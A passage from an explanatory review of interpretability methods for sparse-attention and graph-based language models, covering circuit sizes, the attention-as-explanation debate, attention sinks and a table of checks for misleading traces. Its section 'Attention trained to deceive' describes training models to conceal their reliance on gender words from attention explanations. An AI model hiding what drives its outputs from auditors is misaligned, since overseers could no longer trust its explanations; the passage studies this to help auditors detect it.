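$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\big[|A_\ell|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau.$$

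Here $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, CE is the model's prediction loss, $\tau$ is the highest loss allowed and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The objective, whose multiplier is adjusted automatically to keep the loss near $\tau$, is almost the same as GraphMask's, but this method changes the model's parameters and GraphMask does not.

A closed gate blocks a position's message, but that position can still affect the weights of open edges because the softmax runs over every position. Suppose the query and key vectors have 64 numbers each, so their dot product is divided by 8 before the softmax. One position has a dot product of 8 and nine have −8. The first gate is almost certainly open and the others closed, but the open edge has a weight of only 0.45. If the nine dot products were −16 instead, the weight would be 0.69. The words at the nine closed positions can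 thus increase the open edge's weight by about half, even though they send no messages. A head with nothing useful to pass on can close all its gates, so it has less need of an attention sink.

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, with 7 billion. GPT-2 ended with 0.22 per cent of its attention edges open and OLMo-7B with 0.44 per cent. They set the loss limits 0.02 and 0.04 above the original models' losses, which corresponds to perplexities about 2 and 4 per cent higher. These increases are small and of the same order as the Graph Machine's.

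The two similar percentages leave very different numbers of edges to read. The GPT-2 texts had 64 tokens, so 0.22 per cent is about five edges per head, or about 660 in the whole model. The OLMo texts had 512 tokens, so 0.44 per cent is about 580 edges per head, or about 590,000 in the whole model, and someone explaining an OLMo answer would still have to choose which edges to show.

Letting the number of edges vary seems useful in itself. GPT-2's heads averaged far less than one open edge per token, while a Graph Machine head retrieves the same number of positions for every token, so some of its pointers may be there only because the number is fixed.

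### Smaller circuits

To find out whether sparser attention is easier to explain, Draye and colleagues looked for circuits, which are parts of a model that can produce a particular behaviour by themselves. In one task, the model has to supply "John" as the recipient when Mary and John go to the park and Mary gives someone a ball.

They paired each prompt with an altered one that leads to a different answer. They replaced each component's activity with its activity on the altered prompt and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. They then kept components in order of effect, largest first, until these accounted for 90 per cent of the preference. Depending on the task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges than the originals. For copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61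 for the original.

Part of the gap may come from how components were ranked. If two heads in a dense model can substitute for each other, replacing either one alone changes little, so both rank low and the circuit has to grow large before it includes them. The sparse models had smaller circuits on every task, so the direction of the result seems reliable, but the factor of 97 is less certain.

A small sparse-attention model trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers shows more clearly what sparse attention can offer. In its first layer, each digit of the answer draws on the two digits to be added. In the next, it draws on the carry, but only when there is one. A comparable dense model also got the sums right, but its attention was spread so widely that no such procedure was visible. The sparse pattern is easy to check because the procedure for addition is familiar, but few questions put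 to a language model have a procedure we know this well.

### The original model or a new one?

The sparse GPT-2 organises its computation differently from the original. Draye and colleagues found that the most important heads in the two versions overlapped by 40 to 50 per cent. Individual edges overlapped by 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent when heads were paired at random. They consider this unsurprising because they aimed to reorganise the model's computation rather than preserve it.

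This matters little if people use the sparse model, since the trace and the answer then come from the same model. But a company might run the dense version and show its users traces from a sparse copy. Both versions might answer "Sweden" to the park question, the copy by way of Stockholm and the original through many weaker cues. The trace would accurately show how the copy reached the answer, but users would have received theirs from the dense version.

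Draye and colleagues found it helpful to also train the sparse model to match the original's probabilities, but two models can compute the same probabilities in different ways. An auditor given a trace from a sparse copy should therefore ask for the overlap on the question at hand, and for a test of the traced edges in the model that people use.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse attention

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, make the model's weights sparse. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until about one in a thousand remains in the sparsest models. An edge here is a nonzero weight joining two small parts of the network, such as a neuron and one channel of the residual connection. Like the fixed weights in the Dragon Hatchling, these edges are the same for every text, and only the activity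 passing along them changes.

The OpenAI researchers trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit badly damaged it.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. A later head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. A trace of attention between tokens would show a heavy edge from the opening mark to the last token. The circuit also shows what information was copied, which an edge trace normally does not.

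Another circuit detects whether one list lies inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close the list wrongly. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a previously unseen error is much better evidence for an explanation than a plausible-looking diagram.

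Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They examined three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits seemed simple, and each took about a day's work.

They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one beside it, with learned "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to its value for single ones and translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. This partly answers the objection to sparse copies, because the intervention takes place in the original model. A second example, about when to write a colon, worked less well, and they describe both results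 as preliminary.

### What the GTLM attention map illustrates

*Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* keeps attention dense and adds information about a graph to the scores. In its Graph Transformer Language Model, or GTLM, the score between token $i$ in node $u$ and token $j$ in node $v$ is

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b(u,v).$$

The learned term $b(u,v)$ depends on the distance between nodes $u$ and $v$, the chance that a random walk leads from one to the other, and the directions of the links. A low value makes an attention weight small but never zero, so a GTLM trace cannot rule out a direct message between the two nodes.

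The attention map used to illustrate message passing shows one head on one artificial graph, and the paper states that this head was chosen because it best illustrated the point. Some other heads instead gave high weights to nodes that were not connected. The paper reports no test that involved removing an edge or changing a weight.

The task of telling whether two nodes are connected also makes the pattern easy to produce. A random walk has zero probability of moving between separate parts of the graph, so the term $b(u,v)$ can separate connected from unconnected nodes in a single layer. A head could therefore show this map even if no information had passed from node to node.

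Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence that GTLM follows links. Each node contains a long text with a code and two references to other nodes, one of them a decoy. The model has to follow four correct references and report the code in the last node. With 128 nodes of 512 tokens each, GTLM was right 98.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for the same base model trained on plain text. In a three-step version with 32 nodes, using graph distances alone would give 15.6 per cent accuracy, while GTLM scored 99 per cent. GTLM must therefore be combining the links with the text, but the result doesn't show which edges led to any one answer.

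How much the graph terms matter depends on the task. Removing them lowered average accuracy on questions about abstract graphs from 85.7 to 33.2 per cent, but lowered the F1 score on Cora only from 91.3 to 90.2. A graph trace would therefore explain very little about a Cora answer, even if the attention map looked clear.

### The case for dense models

Dense attention doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what may be connected. De Cao and colleagues' graph for the park question would have had no node for Stockholm, and no method of scoring edges could have added one. Hou concludes from the small Graph Machine that most dense attention is "highly trimmable", but expects some of it to remain valuable in language models. Hou describes the choice as a trade-off between following known relations and searching the whole text.

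Researchers can also look for sparse structure after training, using units smaller than tokens. The usual units are features, which are patterns of activity that ideally correspond to one recognisable concept each. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the leading method. It trains a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's multi-layer perceptrons using a small number of active features at a time. For a given prompt, the strength of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

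$$r_{s \to t} = \sum_\ell z_s\, e_t^{\top} J_\ell\, u_s^{\ell}.$$

Here $z_s$ is the activity of the source feature, and $u_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it adds at layer $\ell$ per unit of activity. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how attention and the residual connections carry that vector to where feature $t$ reads its input, and $e_t$ picks out the part that $t$ responds to. If the source has an activity of 2 and each unit of activity raises the target's input by 0.3 in total over all these routes, the edge has a strength of 0.6.

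The result is an attribution graph whose nodes have descriptions. For the park question, it might contain an edge from a feature for Stockholm to one for Sweden, even if no token in the question mentions either. Edge strengths can be negative, so unlike attention weights, they can also show evidence against an answer. Gao and colleagues note that the method has already yielded circuits from models in commercial use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper, argues in its title for using a model's own neurons as the units instead.

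These graphs are imperfect too. The transcoder only approximates the perceptrons, and the descriptions of its features are interpretations. The calculation also holds the attention weights fixed, so it shows what passed from one token to another but not why the model attended there. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit found by any method typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour being studied. Training a transcoder also takes a lot of compute, whereas a graph-based model produces its trace as it runs. Draye and colleagues had enough compute to train transcoders for GPT-2 but not for OLMo-7B.

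Sparse attention makes the edges of a feature graph easier to trace to attention heads. Draye and colleagues built feature graphs for the original and the sparse GPT-2 and traced each edge to the heads behind it. Accounting for 90 per cent of an edge's strength took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs in the sparse model. For a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The analysis also took minutes rather than hours with the sparse model, because closed gates need no calculation.

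The table compares the designs on the three advantages separately.

| Design | What an edge joins | Few edges | Exact zeros | Known meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | Entities | Yes | Yes, but the text encoder bypasses the graph | Yes, from relation labels |
| Graph Machine | Tokens | In 21 of 28 layers | In the same 21 layers | No |
| Sparse post-training | Tokens | In short texts | Yes, for messages | No |
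| Weight-sparse Transformer | Neurons and channels | In circuits for simple tasks | Yes, for weights | Only after investigation |
| GTLM | Tokens within graph nodes | No | No | For the graph's links, not for attention |
| Dense model with a feature graph | Features | After pruning | No | Approximately, from feature descriptions |

### Comparing two models on equal terms

A raw count of edges favours any model that has few of them, even if those edges explain nothing. A fairer comparison counts how many edges each model needs to keep most of its preference for an answer. Suppose a dense model needs 400 edges to keep 90 per cent of its preference for "Sweden" over "Denmark", and a graph-based model needs 20. The graph-based model's trace is meaningfully shorter, provided that the 20 were chosen from all its edges, including those in its dense layers.

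Both models should also have a similar loss and answer the same questions correctly, and the method of removing edges should be the same for both. Draye and colleagues tried replacing activity with zeros and with averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. That is reasonable for finding small circuits, but it could make a comparison depend on the method of removal. Trying more than one way of ranking the edges would also help, since a poor ranking makes a circuit look larger than it is.

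Plotting the share of the gap kept against the number of edges is more informative than choosing a single cut-off. In Kervadec and colleagues' plots, the error falls steeply at first and then slowly as edges are added, so a dense model can look sparse or dense depending on whether the edges must reproduce only its top answer or its full set of probabilities. Nobody appears to have published such a curve for the Graph Machine.

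## Recognising a misleading trace

A trace can record every weight correctly and still mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer. In 2019, researchers began disputing whether attention weights explain anything, and most of the arguments apply to graph edges too. Most of the models they tested processed text with a recurrent network, which goes through the words in order and produces a vector for each. A single attention layer then took a weighted sum of these vectors, and a classifier used the result. This layer is in effect a star-shaped graph, with one edge from each word to the output.

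### Whether attention is an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain an answer, very different weights should produce a different answer. They kept a trained model's word vectors fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recomputed the output each time. It often hardly changed. For example, the model gave one film review a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), with a high weight on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006.

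"Attention Is Not Explanation" also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For the film review, the new weights emphasised "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. A reader relying on them would attribute the low score to a word with no bearing on the film's quality. However, the limit still allows a score to fall from 0.01 to 0.002, which raises the odds against a positive review from 99:1 to 499:1.

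Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classification changed. In models that weighted whole sentences, it stayed the same in about 86 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight.

Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights carried some information. But they were a poor guide to which items the model needed. Serrano and Smith also removed items in order of gradient. In every model whose word vectors drew on surrounding words, the texts where the gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the weight order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

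In *Attention is not not Explanation*, one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's (2019) two replies to Jain and Wallace was that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and adjusted them separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights.

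Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second model to imitate the first one's outputs while making its attention as different as possible, using one set of parameters for all texts. On four datasets, the second model was about as accurate as the first even though their attention patterns diverged by more than 0.4 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But on most datasets, larger differences in attention made the imitation worse, and the weights could vary much less freely than the text-by-text search had suggested.

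They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that looks at every word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with alternative ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter, and the alternatives mostly didn't. (On one set of hospital records, the two did equally well.)

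Their second reply was that attention may provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. This is less convincing for a trace that is supposed to be faithful. If either of two sets of messages would have produced the answer, a trace that lists one set can record the run correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the answer depended on that set. The first reply is stronger, because weights that the model never computed are not a record of what it did.

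Wiegreffe and Pinter also suggested checking whether a task needs attention at all. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, while the score for detecting diabetes in hospital records fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, the pattern of weights can't explain much. The same check is easy to run on a graph-based model by giving all the edges into a node equal shares.

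*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to measure importance when other methods, such as gradients, exist for that purpose. The question is also worth asking about edges. The graph can limit which edges to examine, and a gradient method can score them.

### Which objections an exact zero answers

Jain and Wallace suggested that hard, sparse attention might be more transparent, because the model would then use only the inputs it selected. Setting weights to exactly zero does resolve two of the objections. First, evidence can't be spread across hundreds of tiny weights if those weights are zero. In models that weighted individual words, often hundreds of them, Serrano and Smith frequently had to remove a large share of the words to change the decision. Second, a long vector can make up for a small weight but not for a zero weight, since 0.001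 × 500 is 0.5 but 0 × 500 is 0.

The objection about alternative patterns still applies to the edges that remain. A node with one incoming edge has no alternative weights, but a Graph Machine token with four pointers could have pointed to other positions. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's approach, a fair alternative would be the pointers from a model trained with a different random seed. Hou's language versions all share one seed, so they don't allow this comparison.

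Exact zeros in the attention weights also don't stop a word's vector from containing information from other words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* with sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can produce zeros. They measured how evenly the input words influenced each vector, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The averages ran from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax and from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax. The zeros therefore show which vectors the model used, but not which input words influenced its output.

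Meister and colleagues found that making attention sparser on film reviews weakened the correlation between the attention weights and the importance of the words. They also report that influence on the answer spread over more words as attention got sparser, but their printed correlations have the opposite sign to the one this would require, so that finding is best set aside until someone repeats it. Barez and colleagues list interpretable patterns as the benefit of training attention to be sparse. These patterns are certainly easier to read, but the weaker correlation on film reviews is a reason to test them before relying on them.

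Hard selection can also reduce accuracy. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) found that a model that passed only one patch of its input to the classifier picked the relevant patch more often but was less accurate and harder to train.

### How a sink tops the ranking

Suppose that, in one layer of a model answering the park question, the Sweden node has three incoming edges.

| Sender | Attention weight | Vector length | Message length |
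|---|---|---|---|
| Padding token | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Stockholm | 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Thorildsplan | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The padding token is an attention sink, with the highest weight and the shortest message vector. If it also has edges to most other nodes, it will probably rank first among senders across the whole graph.

A removal test can seem to confirm this ranking. If we delete the padding edge and let the softmax rescale the other weights, Stockholm's weight rises from 0.15 to 0.75 and its message becomes five times as long. The answer may well change, but only because Stockholm's message grew. Setting the padding message to zero without rescaling the other weights avoids the problem.

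### Why some graph Transformers rarely form sinks

Graph Transformers combine Transformer attention with information about a graph's structure. In *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, Bismuth (2026) studied several trained on molecules of about 23 atoms. A node counted as a sink in a head if it received more than 0.3 of that head's attention, averaged over all the nodes. The main measure, the largest share of heads with the same sink, was 95 to 100 per cent in small language models given texts of the same length, 42 per cent in the graph Transformer GraphGPS and 9 per cent in another, GRIT.

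Bismuth proved three limits on how much attention a node can receive. If a model treats identical nodes alike and a node is one of $m$ identical nodes, it can receive at most $1/m$ on average. If nodes attend mostly to their neighbours, a node with few neighbours can't receive much in total. The third limit comes from the softmax, which can concentrate on one node only if the scores differ enough. In a 23-atom molecule, a sink requires a gap between the highest and lowest scores of at least

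$$\ln\frac{22 \times 0.3}{0.7} \approx 2.24.$$

None of these limits explained why GRIT had so few sinks. The first two ruled out a sink in at most 5.1 per cent of heads, and GRIT's scores could differ by more than 2.24. The main cause was the scoring formula. GraphGPS uses dot products, which grow with the length of a node's vector, so a node with a long vector can attract attention from everywhere. GRIT's scores level off, and replacing its formula with a dot product raised the share of heads with a common sink from 9 to 68 per cent.

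The change also made GRIT much less accurate, and this loss of accuracy could have been the real cause. But Bismuth also compared two further models that were equally accurate and had no access to the graph's structure. The share was 21 per cent with GRIT's formula and 53 per cent with dot products, so the formula affects the share even when accuracy is the same.

In the models with dot products, removing all attention to the most-attended node did little more damage than removing a random node. In GRIT, it led to about twice the error. A high weight is therefore better evidence of importance in GRIT. GRIT's formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because the difference almost disappeared in the version without the graph's structure. All these results come from tests on molecules, so language models may behave differently.

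The Graph Machine uses dot products, and the padding token that its spare slots point to is an obvious candidate for a sink. The second limit is less of a problem for ordinary nodes in a sparse graph, because few nodes can attend to each one. For example, if a graph has 200 nodes that attend only to themselves and their neighbours, a node with five neighbours can receive at most 3 per cent of the average attention. A padding token linked to many nodes could receive much more. Hou doesn't report how much weight the padding token receives or how long its messages are, though both would be easy to log.

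### Removing sinks from graph tokens

*When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaGA and TEA-GLM, which give a language model a graph as special tokens. It defined a sink as a graph token with extremely large values in a few dimensions of its vector, whether or not it receives high attention. LLaGA's two strongest sinks were always padding tokens, and the token for the paper it was classifying was never a sink. In TEA-GLM, which uses five graph tokens, the sinks were usually the first two, but the other three often received more attention.

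The table gives accuracy on sorting papers by subject after removing the two strongest sinks or two random graph tokens that weren't sinks.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged (%) | Sinks removed (%) | Other tokens removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Arxiv | 77.0 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| LLaGA, Cora | 88.4 | 88.0 | 80.5 |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 94.6 | 95.0 | 89.2 |
| TEA-GLM, Arxiv | 56.7 | 56.7 | 44.4 |
| TEA-GLM, Cora | 13.3 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
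| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.4 |

Removing the sinks made almost no difference. The comparison for LLaGA is a little unfair, because the sinks were padding and the other tokens included real papers. Removing padding tokens that weren't sinks would be a better control. On PubMed, TEA-GLM did about as well whichever tokens were removed, so it probably made little use of its graph tokens there. The contrast between removing sinks and removing other tokens was also weaker when the models had to predict links between papers, where removing the sinks lowered TEA-GLM's accuracy on Cora from 63.7 to 60.3 per cent.

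When Zhang and colleagues removed all of LLaGA's sinks, new ones appeared among the remaining tokens, so anyone who removes sinks to clean up a trace should check for new ones. LLaGA also gave its padding tokens more attention when the prompt contained fewer real neighbours. High total attention on graph tokens can therefore be a sign that the graph is nearly empty.

Language models that read a graph as ordinary text also tend to give the first tokens too much attention. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) called the effect on their understanding of the graph an open question.

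### When the label misnames the content

Suppose a text about Stockholm also mentions the krona, Sweden's currency. After the first layer, the Stockholm node's vector is 30 per cent its own earlier content and 70 per cent content from "krona". In the second layer, Stockholm sends this vector to Sweden with a weight of 0.9, of which 0.27 traces back to Stockholm's own content and 0.63 to "krona". The trace shows a heavy edge from Stockholm to Sweden, so a reader could mistake a message mostly about currency for evidence that the model used knowledge of capital cities.

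The 2019 experiments suggest that this kind of mixing caused much of the trouble with attention weights. Serrano and Smith also trained models whose word vectors contained nothing from other words. In those models, removing far fewer items was enough to change the decision, and ranking items by weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern. On film reviews, the correlation between weights and gradients was about 0.37 with a recurrent network and 0.65 with a simple encoder that kept the words separate.

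One can check an edge's label by replacing the word at the sending node, rerunning the model and measuring how much the message changes, then doing the same for the words that fed into that node. If replacing "krona" changes the message that the "Stockholm" node sends to the "Sweden" node more than replacing "Stockholm" does, the edge's label is misleading.

A different design might make the content of a node's vector easier to read. Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, point out that averaging over neighbours obscures what the vector means, even when attention weights show which neighbours contributed. After each layer, their model converts every node's vector into shares of a set of learned concepts, so people can follow how a node's concepts change. They still have to work out what each concept means. The model's accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary graph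 networks, but it was tested on artificial graphs and molecules, not on language.

### When neighbours are interchangeable

A node may have two neighbours with almost identical vectors, such as two mentions of Stockholm in similar sentences. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.02), with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The combined message is (0.998, 0.002). Swapping the weights gives (0.982, 0.018), which is nearly the same. A trace would rank the first mention far above the second, but the model would have behaved much the same with either one.

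The two ways of removing an edge give opposite results. Setting the first message to zero leaves a combined message of (0.098, 0.002), so about 90 per cent of the content disappears and the edge looks essential. Deleting the edge and rescaling gives the second neighbour all the weight, so the combined message becomes (0.98, 0.02) and the edge looks irrelevant. The model needs the content but does not need it from that particular neighbour, so an accurate trace would present the two mentions as a group.

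Shuffling weights among neighbours with similar vectors is a quick way to find such groups. Similar vectors probably also explain why shuffling had so little effect in Jain and Wallace's experiments. A recurrent network can spread the same information over many word vectors, so it matters less which one gets the weight.

Repeated message passing can also make nodes more alike, a problem known as over-smoothing, but this doesn't always happen. Bismuth found that node vectors became more distinct from their average over the ten layers of every model tested. It is therefore better to measure how similar the vectors are than to assume it from the number of layers.

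### Attention trained to deceive

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little attention on words that they relied on. They added a penalty to the usual training objective,

$$-\lambda \ln(1 - A),$$

where $A$ is the total attention on the chosen words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is 1, the penalty is 0.69 when half the attention falls on those words and only 0.01 when 1 per cent does.

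In one task, a model read short biographies and decided whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had chosen the data so that gender words such as "she" and "Mr" were useful clues. A recurrent model put 50.3 per cent of its attention on these words. When training penalised this attention, the share fell to 0.08 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. A model trained without gender words reached only 93.3 per cent, so the penalised model was almost certainly still using them.

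Inspecting each attention head separately wouldn't necessarily have exposed the deception. In a version with BERT, Pruthi and colleagues penalised whichever head gave the gender words the most attention. The largest share of attention that any head gave those words fell from 99.7 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

The researchers found two ways in which models kept using words that had little or no attention weight. Recurrent models moved the information into neighbouring words before the attention layer. In a task that depended entirely on pronouns, one such model was still right more than 99 per cent of the time after the researchers set the pronouns' attention to zero. A simpler model couldn't move information between words, so it made the pronouns' vectors much longer to offset their tiny weights. Measuring message length would reveal the second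 method but not the first.

The training didn't always work. On a sentiment task, two of the simpler models became much less accurate as their attention to the relevant words fell, although BERT did not.

A developer could use the same penalty on a graph-based model, for example by training a hiring model to put almost no weight on edges from the node for "Ms". Forcing those weights to exactly zero would prevent the model from compensating with longer vectors, but the information could still spread through a text encoder or dense layers. A team might produce a misleading trace without intending to deceive anyone, by adding the penalty to make the model fairer and then taking the clean trace as proof of success.

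An auditor should not accept a low edge score as evidence that a model ignores something, such as a person's gender. A better test is to change "Ms" to "Mr" and "her" to "his" throughout the text, rerun the whole model and compare the answers. This test can detect the effect of gender whichever path the information takes through the model. The auditor should also ask for the training objective, because any penalty on attention or on edges changes what a low score means.

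### How traces affect people's judgement

Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students 50 biographies from each of three models, with the most-attended words highlighted, and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes in 66 per cent of cases for the original model, but never for the model trained to hide its use of gender. They rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions at 3.00 out of 4 for the original model and 2.67 for the deceptive one.

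With only three participants, the exact figures mean little. Gender words also added only about three points of accuracy, so 66 per cent isn't necessarily the right answer for the original model. But the participants clearly relied on the highlights, and the deceptive ones led them to conclude that a model that used gender did not. The third model, built with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, put most of its attention on a single uninformative word. Its highlights scored only 1.00, which suggests that people notice absurd explanations more easily than plausible false ones. Even so, the participants never said that gender had influenced this model either.

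In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) deliberately chose tasks where attention weights agreed well with other measures of importance. They still concluded from experiments with people that attention explanations were unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance. Magister and Liò note that Akula and Zhu didn't test whether the weights were faithful to the model. More trust also isn't always better, since a good explanation of a bad model should reduce trust.

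No published study appears to have tested whether edge traces from graph-based language models improve people's judgement. A useful study would include some traces that the researchers know to be misleading. It would measure whether people who see the traces spot the model's errors as often as people who see only the answer and its sources.

### Failures, signs and checks

The table also includes failures from earlier sections that can look convincing in a trace.

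| Failure | Sign in the trace | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | One sender, often padding or a first token, has high weights into many nodes | Rank edges by message length, and silence the sender without rescaling the other weights |
| Reference node mistaken for a sink | The same pattern, but with large messages | Block its messages and see whether the answer changes |
| Mislabelled content | The sender received large messages in earlier layers | Replace the sender's word, then the words that fed into it, and compare the changes in its message |
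| Interchangeable neighbours | Several senders have nearly identical vectors | Swap their weights, and compare silencing the top edge with deleting it |
| Evidence spread over many weak edges | The top edges hold only a small share of the total | Remove edges in order of gradient as well as weight, and count how many it takes to change the answer |
| Weights that the model doesn't need | Often none | Give all the edges into each node equal weight |
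| Attention trained to deceive | Almost no weight on words that should matter, sometimes with unusually long vectors | Change those words in the input and rerun the whole model |
| Hindsight bias | A very short list of edges, mostly close to the answer | Remove the listed edges as well as testing them alone |
| Answer that bypasses the graph | Often none | Give the trained model graphs from other questions |
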